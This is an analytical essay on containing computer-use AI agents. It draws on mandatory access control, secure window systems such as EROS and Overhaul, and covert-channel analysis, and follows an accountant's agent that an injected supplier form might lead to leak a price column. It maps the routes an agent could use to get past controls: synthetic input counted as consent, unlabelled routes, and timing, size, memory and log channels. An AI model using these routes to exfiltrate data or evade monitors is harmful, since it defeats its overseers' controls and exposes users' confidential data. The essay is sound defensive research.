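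Lipner, who had reviewed the criteria before publication, concluded that mandatory security had been a dead end. By the late 1990s, evaluated products withstood attacks no better than other products. In 2014, officials running the American successor scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not justify their cost.

### What survives in ordinary systems

Type enforcement, one of LOCK's mechanisms, has outlasted the old class names. It puts each running program in a domain and gives each piece of data a type, and a fixed table lists what each domain may do with each type. It doesn't rank domains or types in levels. SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released in 2000, brought type enforcement to Linux. Red Hat's Linux enables SELinux by default, and Android has applied it to every app since 2014. Lipner's view that it had little use outside national security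 work describes dedicated high-security installations better than SELinux as a whole. Windows has had a simple form of Biba's rule since Vista. By default, it stops programs at a low integrity level from writing to objects at a higher one.

Type enforcement can also handle the accountant's exception. The table could let the agent's domain write only drafts, a checking program read drafts and write cleared values, and a sending program read only cleared values. Smith calls this an assured pipeline, because data cannot reach the end without passing through the checker. The checker is still a trusted program that must be correct, but it is far smaller than the agent.

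This works if the agent writes files and another program sends them. It works much less well if the agent operates a browser, because the browser acts on the agent's clicks with the browser's own permissions. SELinux can stop the agent's own process from opening a network connection, but it lets the browser open one, and the agent's click looks the same as the accountant's at the level of processes and files.

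### CSAgent: rules by purpose

Several researchers have written mandatory rules that apply to agents' actions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) labels tool results for privacy and integrity, as in the Bell-LaPadula and Biba models. It warns that overly coarse rules produce many false alarms.

In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) present CSAgent, an access control system that they compare to SELinux. It covers clicks as well as commands. Its rules apply to functions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and each function is normal, conditional or dangerous. Normal functions always run, and dangerous ones need special handling such as the user's confirmation. A conditional function runs only if the current situation satisfies every rule in the policy for that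 function and the user's purpose. For example, an agent cleaning up temporary files may delete only old files in temporary folders, while an agent removing a particular file may delete only a file that the user named and the system does not need.

In CSAgent, a language model drafts the rules while developers build or adapt an application, and people can review them. Earlier systems had a model write rules during the task. Gong and colleagues found that policies generated repeatedly for the same function had an average similarity of only 0.76, even with the model's randomness set to zero. CSAgent still uses a model at run time to identify the purpose of the task, but that model works from the user's request and trusted system data, which a hostile web page cannot easily alter.

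On AgentDojo, the prompt injection test also used for Kairos, CSAgent cut the rate of successful attacks from 47.18% to 1.97%. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps and the only one of the three tests to involve a graphical interface, CSAgent let through 1.21% of unwanted actions, compared with 5.09% under rules written at run time. The AndroidWorld result is weaker evidence than it looks because Gong and colleagues paired user requests with mismatched actions, which tests the rules but not a live agent under attack. They also report that CSAgent blocked every such action after one round of revising the rules, but by then they knew which actions the rules had missed.

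The delay averaged 6.83% but reached 48.46% on AgentDojo. Agents under attack completed 35.48% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 53.75%. Gong and colleagues had marked email and the web as untrusted, so CSAgent stopped for confirmation whenever a task depended on either, and each stop counted as a failure. The supplier's form would cause similar stops.

Gong and colleagues prove that CSAgent never permits an unsafe operation, but they define a conditional operation as safe if it satisfies the policy. The proof therefore shows that the agent cannot get around the rules, assuming that the enforcement works, but not that the rules are right. The enforcement also depends on the agent's software checking each action with CSAgent first, which Gong and colleagues assume it does. SELinux does not need this cooperation, because the kernel intercepts the request. CSAgent is also not fully mandatory, since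 a user can approve an action that its rules would block.

### Why a click is hard to write a rule for

An access rule applies to an operation on an object, but a click at a pair of coordinates identifies neither. CSAgent therefore reads the structured description of the screen at the moment of the click, finds the element under the coordinates, and uses the element's identifiers to look up the function and its policy.

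Someone must first work out what each interface element does. Phone app developers rarely document this, and they name the relevant code in many different ways. Gong and colleagues use a language model to read an app's source code and find its event handlers, the code that runs when someone uses a control. Conventional analysis software then traces what other code each handler calls. Their method found nearly twice as many elements as one earlier tool and about four times as many as another.

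They acknowledge that the need for source code could hold back adoption, and that websites are more fragmented than apps. The accountant doesn't have the source code of the supplier's site, and the supplier can change the site at any time. Some programs, such as remote desktop clients, also draw their contents as a picture, so the structured description shows only one large rectangle.

Besides identifying the button, the rule has to account for everything the agent has entered since the page loaded, because "Submit" sends whatever the form contains. Clicking it is acceptable if the agent has typed twelve figures, but not if it has pasted the whole column.

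### One effect, several routes

An agent that cannot do something by clicking may be able to do it another way. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent permitted to give a reader access to one code repository. The graphical dialog includes a check, but an equivalent typed command reaches the same records without one. Their October 2026 design covers five kinds of interface: clicks, typed commands, application programming interfaces (APIs), scripts, and servers using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

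1. The organisation running the agent lists every route by which the agent can cause a lasting effect, and places a checkpoint on each.
2. A converter for each route turns the concrete action into a common description with ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the recipient, the quantity and the class of data. For a graphical interface, it can collect several events before it produces a description, and it rejects anything ambiguous.
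3. The policy judges the description without regard to the interface. If it allows the effect, the system issues a ticket valid for that route only.
4. Just before the effect happens, the system converts the action again and checks that nothing relevant has changed. It reports success only if the destination returns a matching receipt. If the effect may have happened but no valid receipt arrives, it reports the outcome as indeterminate.

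The policy gives the same decision for a click and a script that have the same effect, but a ticket issued for one is not valid for the other, because a script may fill in different defaults. In the accountant's case, the converter could treat all the typing and the final click as one submission with twelve named values, which a rule can check.

The design also considers earlier actions. If the agent reads a confidential document and then sends a message that uses it, the system treats the two steps together as a disclosure, even if each would be acceptable alone. It links the steps through a labelled reference that the first one returns. An agent that reads a figure off the screen and retypes it would probably escape this check, since no reference passes between the steps.

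Zhu and Wang proved their guarantees under stated assumptions and tested a reference version with 12 kinds of effect and 60 routes. Of 3,464 runs, the system allowed 960 directly, allowed 192 after the agent obtained a new ticket, and refused 2,312. Their checks also caught all 24 deliberate faults in the coverage of routes and all 720 in the converters. Because the runs used a simulated environment, they show that the protocol behaves as designed, but they don't show that it can be fitted to a real desktop.

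The main assumption is that the list of routes matches the real system exactly. Formally, every path from a registered entry point to its lasting effect must pass through a checkpoint. A program can verify this for the listed routes, but Zhu and Wang don't claim to discover routes that are covert or were left off the list. The accountant's firm could plausibly write a complete list for a virtual machine with one browser, one spreadsheet and no terminal, but almost certainly not for the accountant's everyday desktop, where any installed application may have its own way to send a file.

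## Controlling the screen, the clipboard and the input devices

The Linux kernel treats a graphical application as an ordinary process connected to the window system, the software that draws windows and delivers clicks and keystrokes. *Application of the Flask Architecture to the X Window System Server* (Walsh, 2007) explains that the kernel does not interpret what passes over that connection. SELinux could therefore bar an application from the window system altogether, but it could not let the application draw its own windows while stopping it from reading another application's. An agent that copies a column from the workbook and pastes it into the supplier's page does both through the window system, so a rule against this has to be enforced there.

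### Why window systems trusted every program

*Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) traces most modern window systems to the Xerox Alto, a single-user computer whose designers assumed that applications were friendly and wanted them to cooperate. Microsoft Windows and the X Window System, long the standard on Unix and Linux, inherited that assumption.

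In X, a program called the X server controls the display, keyboard and mouse, and applications connect to it as clients. The server checked clients when they connected but hardly limited them afterwards. According to Kilpatrick, Salamon and Vance (2003), in *Securing The X Window System With SELinux*, any connected client could:

- read the contents of any window, as screenshot programs do
- watch the keyboard and mouse, or seize their input
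- send invented keystrokes to another application, including commands to a terminal
- draw in another application's window, so that it displayed false information

The clipboard was equally open. When a user copied something, the application notified the server that it now owned the clipboard, and the server notified every client that had registered an interest. Any client could then request the contents. Shapiro and colleagues point out that the server could not determine whether the user had done anything to authorise the paste. X's designers chose this deliberately, and their stated aim was to specify "mechanism, not policy".

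A computer-use agent must be able to read other programs' windows and send them input, which are two of the powers on that list. On such a desktop, it can do both without exploiting a flaw.

### Labelled desktops

In 1987 MITRE wrote requirements for the compartmented mode workstation, a desktop on which a user could have windows at several security levels open at once. The requirements, which the Defense Intelligence Agency published, said that each window had to carry a visible label that applications could not forge, and that the workstation had to give the user a trusted path for entering passwords.

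The data had two labels. The system used the sensitivity label to enforce the Bell-LaPadula rules. This encouraged people to work at the highest level they could so that they could read everything, and even their trivial notes then took the high label. The information label was meant to record how sensitive the contents really were. Users set it and could change it later, and the system raised it when more sensitive data flowed in. Any user could paste data into a window with a higher sensitivity label, but only privileged users could paste into a lower one. The user had to be aware of any change of label.

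Enforcing this was harder than comparing two labels, because a paste in X sends messages in both directions. If a Secret program pastes from an Unclassified one, the data travel upward, as the rules allow, but the request travels downward and can carry information with it. An IBM patent by Carson, Ranganathan and colleagues (1996), *Integrity mechanism for data transfer in a windowing system*, put a trusted program, the Selection Manager, between the two. It gave the sending program a stand-in window to deliver to, so the sender never learned which window had made the request. It also showed the user the data and asked for confirmation before changing a label. Carson and colleagues criticised an earlier SecureWare product for letting a program alter the data after the user had approved the transfer, or receive the data before approval.

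The X server was far too large to evaluate to a high standard. Trusted X, a prototype by the defence contractor TRW, therefore ran a separate, untrusted X server for each sensitivity level in use and enclosed the servers in a relatively small amount of trusted code (Epstein, McHugh and colleagues, 1993). Its developers aimed to meet the architectural requirements of class B3 and concluded that high-assurance windowing was feasible. But they also found design flaws in X that, according to Shapiro and colleagues, nobody could fix without losing compatibility.

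Trusted Solaris, a commercial system, instead used one trusted server and duplicated objects for each sensitivity label. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* and its guide for the successor product, the *Solaris Trusted Extensions Developer's Guide*, both describe separate windows, window properties and clipboard selections at each label. In effect, a Confidential program and a Public one on the same screen had different clipboards.

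Compartmented mode workstations kept levels apart, but researchers working on them paid almost no attention to hostile programs within a level. Shapiro and colleagues give the example of a script that imitates a password prompt. Mandatory rules allow two programs with the same label to exchange data, so such a desktop adds very little protection if the accountant puts the agent, the browser and the spreadsheet program in one virtual machine under one label.

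### SELinux inside the X server

SELinux's type enforcement can separate programs more finely, because each program can have its own domain. Kilpatrick and colleagues considered giving every domain its own X server, as Trusted X did for each level, but thought this might use too many resources on a system with many domains and might force users to keep restarting servers. They instead designed permission checks inside a single server. If the policy forbade a paste, the paste would fail as though the clipboard were empty, and ordinary applications would work without modification.

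The design left covert channels unaddressed, as SELinux itself generally did. It also had to trust the window manager, because a program that can move, resize and hide everyone's windows can subvert nearly any policy.

By 2007 the standard X server included general-purpose hooks that let a security module examine each request and each object lookup. Walsh used them to connect the server to SELinux's existing policy. Complete coverage is hard, as a sample rule for screen capture shows. The rule had to cover windows with no background as well as direct requests for a window's contents, because a program can copy whatever shows through a window with no background.

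The server couldn't yet label many kinds of object, so all the windows of one application shared a label, even if a browser had the supplier's page open in one window and the firm's webmail in another. Walsh's sample clipboard policy covered an old eight-slot mechanism but not selections, the preferred method under X's own conventions for copying between applications.

### The EROS Window System

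EROS was a research operating system in which a program could act on an object only if it held a capability, an unforgeable token of authority over that object. Shapiro and colleagues set nine goals for a new EROS window system, which they wrote with isolation as the default.

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| R1. Isolation | Nothing an application does in its session can affect or observe another session |
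| R2. No mutable sharing | The server offers applications no shared state that they can change |
| R3. Few resource types | The server manages as few kinds of object as possible |
| R4. Simple algorithms | The server avoids complex graphics operations whose running time varies widely |
| R5. Restricted communication | Applications can communicate through the server only as far as familiar habits such as cut and paste need |
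| R6. Volitional traceability | No data pass between applications unless the server can identify a user action that authorised it |
| R7. Resource conservatism | The server keeps no queue of incoming requests, limits its output queues, and takes any extra memory from the applications |
| R8. Small size | People can evaluate the whole server; the first target was Trusted X's 30,000 lines |
| R9. Low variance | Each input event goes to one application, and each operation finishes within a short, fixed time |

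Several of these goals limit covert channels as well as accidents. A queue, or an operation that takes a varying amount of time, lets one program affect how long another waits. Mullen's two programs communicated this way on Multics. Shapiro and colleagues also moved drawing out of the server, so each application draws its window in its own memory and the server only copies the result to the screen. This removes the need for the notices that X sent an application whenever part of its window came into view, which a program could manipulate to signal another.

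A paste goes like this:

1. The user presses a key combination that the server recognises, such as Control-V, or clicks a paste button. The application must mark the button's area for the server in advance, and the server displays a special cursor over it. A click counts only if that cursor has been visible for a minimum time.
2. The server checks that the access rules allow data to pass from the source to the destination.
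3. The server creates a block of memory out of storage supplied by the sending application, and hands it to that application.
4. The sender writes the data in its own format and reports that it has finished. It also supplies the means to start a converter, a small program that translates the data into other formats.
5. The server freezes the block, so neither side can alter it.
6. The server gives the recipient the frozen data and access to the converter.

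Freezing the block prevents the last-minute substitution possible in SecureWare's product. The converter prevents a less obvious leak through the recipient's choice of format. In most window systems, the sender offers a list of formats and the recipient's choice goes back to the sender. In EROS, the recipient can instead try formats on its own side, using a converter that the system has verified has no outward channel.

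The server came to under 4,500 lines, including two display drivers, which Shapiro and colleagues put at 2% to 5% of X and about a tenth of earlier trusted window systems. They admit three exceptions to their goals. A paste notifies both applications, so one action produces more than one message. Closing a session also closes any sessions nested inside it. Window records use the server's own memory, so a program could signal by exhausting the supply, and the quota meant to limit this did not yet exist. (They describe the first and third as breaches of R7 and R5, though R9 and R7 fit the wording of their list better.)

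The prototype also enforced no mandatory policy, because the rule check in step 2 was a placeholder that always returned yes. The sender could detect when the recipient released the pasted memory, and could read a signal from the delay. Shapiro and colleagues suspected that their system leaked less than the X Window System through covert channels but did not try to prove it. Few common applications ran on EROS, and the usability test consisted of a co-author's four-year-old using a paint program.

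### Overhaul: permission from recent input

In *Overhaul* (2016), Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda brought a looser version of this idea to ordinary Linux without changing any applications. They observed that a legitimate program usually turns on the camera or reads the clipboard just after the user clicks or types in it.

Their modified X server separates events from physical devices from events that software generates. When a physical event reaches a program, the kernel records the time. If the program later requests the clipboard, the screen, the camera or the microphone, the system grants the request only when

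*t*<sub>request</sub> − *t*<sub>input</sub> < *δ*

with *δ* set to two seconds. Thresholds below one second could refuse legitimate requests. The kernel also passes the recorded time to any process the program starts or sends data to, because a browser may receive a click in one process and open the camera from another. Alerts on the screen, marked with an image that the user has chosen in advance, report access to everything but the clipboard.

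The overhead stayed below 3% even in stress tests, one of which opened the microphone 10 million times. One researcher ran home-made spyware on two computers for 21 days. It captured passwords, emails and pictures of a bank account on the unprotected machine, but nothing on the protected one. In a test with 46 students, a hidden program tried to use the camera while they searched the web. Twenty-four stopped at once to report the alert, 16 mentioned it when asked afterwards, and six noticed nothing.

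Overhaul identifies the user's intent less precisely than the EROS system does. A click anywhere in a program lets it use any of the protected resources for two seconds, and Onarlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot match each event to a precise intention. Overhaul also prevents programs from using these resources unattended, so screenshot tools with a delay timer failed, and a scheduled task that records the screen would fail too.

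### When the agent produces the input

Both designs treat an input event as evidence of what a person wants, but an agent that operates the mouse and keyboard produces such events itself. Neither paper considers AI agents, so this objection is an inference from how the designs work. Onarlioglu and colleagues come closest to raising it when they note that the facilities that let testing tools generate clicks also let malware operate an interface on the user's behalf.

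Overhaul's effect on an agent depends on how the agent's input arrives. If the agent's program generates events in software, as testing tools do, Overhaul does not count them as user input. The data are then safe, but the agent is useless because it cannot paste, and it cannot take a screenshot unless a person has just used the program that takes it.

If the agent instead operates a virtual machine from outside, its clicks can arrive through the machine's simulated mouse, which the system inside treats as hardware. The agent then authorises its own pastes. In the EROS system, a paste caused by an injected instruction would satisfy R6, because the server could trace it to a keystroke.

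The safeguards around the input also depend on a person watching. EROS's special cursor warns the user that a click will paste something, but an agent that takes a screenshot only after acting may never see it. Onarlioglu and colleagues expected users to notice alerts because access follows physical input, so somebody is probably at the machine, but an agent can act when nobody is there. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported in May that users could send Codex tasks from a phone, and that Codex would then click, type and use the clipboard in permitted applications while the Mac's screen was off and locked.

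Some security arguments also assume that input arrives at human speed. When a user drags an item across the screen in the EROS system, the server notifies each window the pointer passes over. Shapiro and colleagues do not consider these notices a significant covert channel because they are "limited by the rate of user input". But a script can move the pointer far faster than a person can, and OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write such scripts. This suggests that the argument holds for an agent only if something limits how fast the agent's events arrive. The server sends the notices only to programs that the rules would allow to receive the item, but the prototype's rules allowed everything.

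A program outside the agent's control could limit the rate of input events by delaying them. This would also slow down legitimate work, particularly dragging and drawing. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft guides to their desktop agents discussed below don't mention such a limit.

### Separate sessions and separate identities

The most direct remedy is to give the agent its own desktop. The Windows agent workspace, still experimental in late 2025, does this with a separate Windows session. Microsoft says the workspace limits the agent's view of the user's desktop activity, which is a weaker claim than saying the agent sees none of it. Microsoft's support page does not specify whether the clipboard is separate.

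This uses less memory and processing than a full virtual machine for common operations. But only an administrator can turn the feature on, and it is then on for everyone who uses the computer. During the preview, an active Copilot conversation kept the machine from sleeping, and anyone shutting it down could get a warning that someone else was still using it. The bigger drawback, as with a virtual machine, is that the accountant's open workbook and signed-in browser are in the accountant's session, not the agent's.

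A separate account also makes the agent's input distinguishable from the user's. Microsoft's design goals include making all of an agent's actions observable and separable from the user's, and it attributes everything done in the workspace to a distinct agent identity. A window system with that information could repair the assumption behind Overhaul and EROS by accepting the agent's click as input but not as consent to a paste between protected windows. However, Microsoft offers the identity for permissions and audit, and a log entry is useful only after the column is gone.

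Even if the machine distinguishes the agent's clicks from the user's, a website may treat them all as the user's. The supplier's site would need to recognise the agent separately, perhaps through its own login with fewer rights, and the accountant can't make the supplier provide one.

On a shared desktop, the user's input is harder to distinguish from the agent's. In Cowork on recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows without taking over the pointer or keyboard, and generally waits while the user is typing, according to Anthropic. Anthropic offers this so that people can keep using the computer, but it also means the agent's events don't have to pass through the physical devices, which would be a useful starting point for labelling them. If an application receives clicks from both the user and the agent, a rule like Overhaul's, which records only when a program last had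 input, cannot establish which of them wanted a later request.

### Clipboards and screenshots

The clipboard should have its own rule because it often holds data unrelated to the task, such as a password from a password manager. Claude Code treats clipboard access as an extra permission, which it requests in the same prompt that lists the applications Claude wants to control. Each approval applies only to the current session. Codex can use the clipboard in any application the user has allowed, so allowing an application largely means allowing clipboard access there too.

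A stricter design gives each session its own clipboard, as TClone does for its branches. The accountant then can't copy the twelve figures from the workbook and paste them into the agent's session in the usual way, so someone must provide a controlled way to transfer them. IBM's Selection Manager is still a reasonable model for this. It shows the person the data and, once they approve, delivers exactly what they approved.

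An agent can move information without a clipboard by reading a price in one window, holding it in the model's context, and typing it in another. Clipboard rules prevent the agent from getting data it was never shown, and they slow it down when it moves a whole column. To stop it from moving a value it has already seen, the system has to either label the agent as a reader of that value, as the compartmented workstation did with its rising information labels, or check what the agent types.

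Claude Code hides unapproved applications until Claude finishes its turn, so the user can't see them either. It also removes its own terminal window from the screenshots, while leaving it visible to the user, so that the model doesn't receive text from the session as though it were part of the desktop. Codex likewise sees only the applications that the user allows.

These controls work on whole windows. Anthropic warns that Claude can see any information visible in the applications it is allowed to use, so an accountant who approves the spreadsheet program exposes every cell on display. A redaction program that covered all but twelve cells would have to identify which data appeared in each part of the picture and keep up as the agent scrolled. Any mistake would either reveal a price or hide a control that the agent needed. Claude Code shrinks its screenshots, from 3456 by 2234 pixels to roughly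 1372 by 887 on one laptop, but it does so for processing rather than to hide data. If tiny text becomes unreadable, as it may, Anthropic advises enlarging it.

### Confirmations the agent cannot give

A confirmation is useful only if the answer comes from a person, which is the old requirement of a trusted path. The EROS system covered every other window in red while a trusted program asked for a password, and reserved a strip at the bottom of the screen that applications could not draw on. These signals help a person recognise a real prompt, but with a computer-use agent, the prompt must also reject the agent's answer.

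Current products do this for a few decisions. OpenAI prevents Codex from approving the Mac's security prompts or authenticating as an administrator. In Claude Code, pressing Escape anywhere stops the agent, which gives the user a trusted path for that one command. The program intercepts the keystroke before any application receives it, so, according to Anthropic, injected instructions cannot use the key to dismiss a dialog.

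Extending this to every consequential action would take a lot of the user's attention. Onarlioglu and colleagues decided against prompts because earlier research had found that Windows users often dismissed them carelessly or turned them off. Current products let users avoid repeated questions by turning a decision about one action into a standing permission. Codex has an "Always allow" choice for each application, and later previews of the Windows workspace let a user permanently allow a particular agent to use the six shared folders.

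The accountant's confirmation prompt is better shown on the host, outside the virtual machine, where the agent's simulated mouse cannot reach it. The program that displays the prompt must read the twelve values directly from the pending submission, because an injected agent could misreport them. It must also hold the submission until the accountant answers, so a form that the agent finishes at midnight waits until morning.

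## Listing the channels that remain

Even if the accountant's virtual machine has its own clipboard and a restricted network, it can share a processor, memory and a disk with other programs. The supplier can still observe when each field is filled in. People must know that such a path exists before they can limit it or decide to accept it. Developers seeking a class B2 evaluation or higher had to search for these paths, and they worked out several ways to do so.

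### Experts in a room

Multics, where Mullen had passed text between two programs, later went through a search of this kind. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), an internal bulletin, describes the method. Several people who know the system's internals shut themselves in a room and review its mechanisms. Each person suggests ways a mechanism might carry information, and the others explain "how stupid the ideas are". This produces a long list of hypotheses, and researchers then test each one to find out whether the channel exists, how hard it is to use and roughly how much it could carry.

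The experts look for information of any kind that one program can set and another can detect, and that has no security label. Loepere says that by far the most common type of channel involves exhausting a resource that the whole system shares. For example, one program either fills a disk or leaves room on it, and another finds out which by asking for space.

This method can cover anything the experts know about, including hardware and undocumented behaviour. It misses whatever they all overlook, and an outsider can't tell how much that is. Gligor considered undocumented, ad hoc searches unacceptable for an evaluation because the evaluators could not repeat them on test cases of their own choosing.

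### Following information through the code

Information-flow analysis is more systematic. The statement *a := b* moves information from *b* to *a*. Less obviously, "if *v* = *k* then *w := b*, else *w := c*" also moves information from *v* to *w*, because *w*'s new value depends on *v*. The analyst gives every variable a security level and writes a formula for each flow, such as level(*a*) ≥ level(*b*). A theorem prover then tries to prove the formulas, and any it can't prove may indicate a leak.

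This finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the specification or code under analysis, but it also produces many false alarms. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, 68 formulas could not be proved, but only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. For one twenty-line program, a tool reported 117 illegal flows, of which 116 were false. The false alarms come largely from assigning fixed levels to variables. The level of a variable inside the kernel often depends on which program is using it, so fixing its level makes legal flows look illegal. A later method avoided many of these errors by also analysing what the code does, including its access checks, but applying it by hand to Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, took two programmer-years.

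The results also depend on what the analyst reads. A formal specification is available early, when the design is still easy to change, but it is incomplete. SCOMP's specification omitted the code for performance monitoring, audit and debugging, and any variable in that code might have been a channel. Reading the source code can in principle reveal every storage channel except those caused by hardware, but in 1993 this was slow work that required highly skilled people.

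### The shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer published a method in 1983 that doesn't require levels for internal variables. Gligor describes it in five steps:

1. Analyse every operation that a program can request from the trusted computing base.
2. Draw a table with these operations as rows and the shared variables as columns. In each cell, record whether the operation alters the variable, views it or does both.
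3. Add indirect views. If an operation views *x*, and the system sets *x* according to *y*, the operation also views *y*.
4. Find each variable that one program can alter and another can view although the policy forbids information to flow between them. Label the result L if the two programs already have an authorised channel, N if the path carries nothing useful, S if sender and receiver are the same program, and P if it is a potential channel.
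5. For each potential channel, look for a realistic scenario in which it would work.

Here is part of the matrix for Secure Xenix, with the system calls as rows.

| System call | File table | Message-queue identifiers | Process identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *creat*: make a file and open it | Alters, views | | |
| *open*: open a file | Alters, views | | |
| *fork*: start a copy of the running program | Alters, but not usably | | Alters, views |
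| *msgget*: obtain a message queue | | Alters, views | |
| *msgctl*: manage or remove a queue | | Alters | |
| *wait*: wait for a child program to finish | | | Alters |

The file table tracks open files across the whole system and has a limited number of entries. Both *creat* and *open* alter the table, because opening a file takes an entry. They also reveal whether the table is full, because they fail when no entry is left. One program can therefore fill the table or leave room in it, and another can detect which by trying to open a file. If the policy forbids the first program to communicate with the second, this is a covert channel.

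*Fork* also alters the file table. The new copy of the program inherits the original's open files, so the kernel increases a count attached to each existing entry instead of taking a new one. A program that tries to open a file therefore gets the same result as before. This makes *fork* and *open* only a potential channel, but an analyst using the matrix alone would report it as a leak. If the analyst treated the count as a separate variable, *fork* would no longer appear to alter the table.

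Whether a channel is real can also depend on the system's state. The *creat* call reduces the number of free inodes, the records that describe files on disk, only if the file doesn't exist yet. If the file exists, *creat* empties it, which increases free disk space. Analysts had to work through such conditions by hand, but Gligor did not consider this especially laborious, because there are typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows at the start of an analysis.

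The bigger weakness is that the matrix depends on the quality of the documents used to build it. Gligor compared a matrix drawn from the Xenix reference manuals with an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code for three file system variables. The manuals omitted about a third of the relevant calls for the file table and about half for another variable. The matrix can include timing channels but doesn't particularly help the analyst find them. To find them, the analyst has to consider every independent source of timing, such as the processor and the input and output devices.

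### Noninterference

It is also possible to try to prove that no channel exists. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed treating a system as a machine that receives inputs from programs and returns outputs to them. Let *w* be a sequence of inputs that ends with one from program *Y*, and let *Y*(*w*) be the output that *Y* then receives. Let *w*/*X* be the same sequence with all of program *X*'s inputs deleted. *X* is noninterfering with *Y* if, for every such sequence,

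*Y*(*w*) = *Y*(*w*/*X*)

In other words, *Y* receives exactly what it would have received if *X* had never done anything, so *X* can't have told it anything.

Checking every possible history would be hopeless. The unwinding theorem, published two years later, makes it possible to check one step at a time instead. Two states of the machine are *Y*-equivalent if *Y* could never tell them apart from its outputs, now or later. *X* is noninterfering with *Y* if and only if every input from *X*, in every state, leads to a state that is *Y*-equivalent to the one before it. In a system with security levels, the analyst labels the state variables and proves three things:

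- What *Y* receives depends only on variables that *Y* is cleared to see.
- An input from a program at a higher level does not change those variables.
- If two states look the same to *Y*, they still look the same after any input.

The Xenix file table fails this test whichever label it gets. If the analyst labels it Secret, whether an Unclassified program can open a file depends on a variable the program isn't cleared to see, which violates the first condition. If the analyst labels it Unclassified, a Secret program alters it by opening a file, which violates the second. A failed proof can therefore point to a channel, and noninterference analysis uncovered covert channels in LOCK.

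Gligor thought the method worked best for showing that trusted programs are isolated, and less well for kernels, which contain many shared variables. No automated tools for large systems were available in 1993. A proof covers only the outputs in the model, so if the model has no clock, the proof doesn't rule out a timing channel.

Some channels, which Gligor calls fundamental, appear in every system, however its designers interpret the policy, because programs share processors, memory and other hardware. Others come from the conventions of a particular system. Unix, for example, refuses to delete a directory that contains files, so a program can learn from the refusal that a directory it may not read isn't empty. Multics allowed the deletion, so it did not have this channel. Anyone listing an agent's channels can include the fundamental ones without a search, but has to search each system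 for the rest.

### Classes that published work names

Work on agents has added to the list. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents and names four kinds of channel that its design can't eliminate: the timing of requests, the size of outputs, the choice of whether to call an interface at all, and the choice among several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a vendor's monitor for outgoing messages and adds images and audio as channels.

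*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tracks ordinary data through seven channels in groups of cooperating agents: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and generated files. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) uses the same seven.

The table combines these with the older work on operating systems and window systems. The last column is partly inference, because most of these sources don't discuss an agent that operates a desktop.

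| Class | Source | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared window-system state | Shapiro and colleagues | Other programs connected to the same window system |
| Clipboard, including requests to paste | Carson and colleagues; Shapiro and colleagues | Programs that share the clipboard |
| Resource exhaustion | Loepere; Gligor | Programs that draw on the same resource |
| Timing on shared hardware | Loepere; Gligor | Programs on the same machine |
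| Timing of messages | Zhao and colleagues; Metere | The recipient, and anyone who can monitor the network |
| Size of messages | Zhao and colleagues; Metere | The recipient, and often anyone who can monitor the network |
| Presence or absence of a message | Zhao and colleagues; Metere | The recipient, and anyone who can monitor the network |
| Choice among acceptable wordings | Zhao and colleagues; Metere | Anyone who reads the text |
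| Images | Metere | Anyone who receives the image |
| Logs | El Yagoubi and colleagues | Anyone with access to the logs, possibly including the company that hosts them |
| Memory | El Yagoubi and colleagues; Ogundoyin and Ikram | Later sessions, and other agents that share the memory |

No design can entirely remove the presence class from an agent that is allowed to communicate. As Metere concedes, the agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

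Logs and memory are different from the other classes, because data can end up there without anyone trying to hide it. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models from 2024, producing 4,979 usable records. In groups of agents, private data appeared where it shouldn't in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9% of runs. Someone checking only the final answers would therefore miss the problem in 41.7% of all runs. (The paper calls this 41.7% of violations, but the figure is the difference between 68.9% and 27.2%, so it is a share of runs.)

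These rates are based on a strict standard, which counts it as a leak when an agent gives a trusted colleague's agent information it didn't need. Newer models may also do better. But the accountant's agent keeps notes and may leave screenshots on the host machine, so a firm that checks only the supplier's form could make the same mistake.

Who can observe a channel also depends on how the system is arranged. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios with different arrangements of agents. The overall leakage rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but disclosure to agents that existed only because of the new arrangement rose from 0% to as much as 52.2%. If the accountant's firm adds a second agent to check the first one's work, it needs to fill in the last column again.

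The lists from the agent papers overlap but don't match. El Yagoubi and colleagues list seven places but leave out timing and the clipboard, while Zhao and colleagues list four residual channels but leave out memory. The lists are therefore more like the one from the Multics meeting than a completed matrix, and combining them doesn't produce a complete list.

### A model without a specification

The matrix and the proofs require a description of what each operation does and when, which a learned model lacks. Nobody can specify the conditions under which it will output one phrase instead of another or pause before a click, so an analyst can't extend the matrix to the model's internal workings.

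One reply is that the analyst doesn't need a specification of the model. The analysts of the 1980s had no specification of the Trojan horse they feared. Their rows were calls to the trusted computing base, and they assumed that a hostile program might make any of those calls. An analyst can treat the model the same way, by examining everything that crosses the boundary and ignoring how the agent decides what to send.

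Zhao and colleagues design their system along these lines and allow for an attacker who fully controls the agent's process. The agent gets 28 operations, such as reading a declared document or sending a message, instead of general system calls. People could realistically fill in a matrix with 28 rows. The system exists only as a design, but an earlier system, FIDES, enforces noninterference by tracking labels on data while an agent works. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that FIDES blocked every policy violation on the AgentDojo test of prompt injection.

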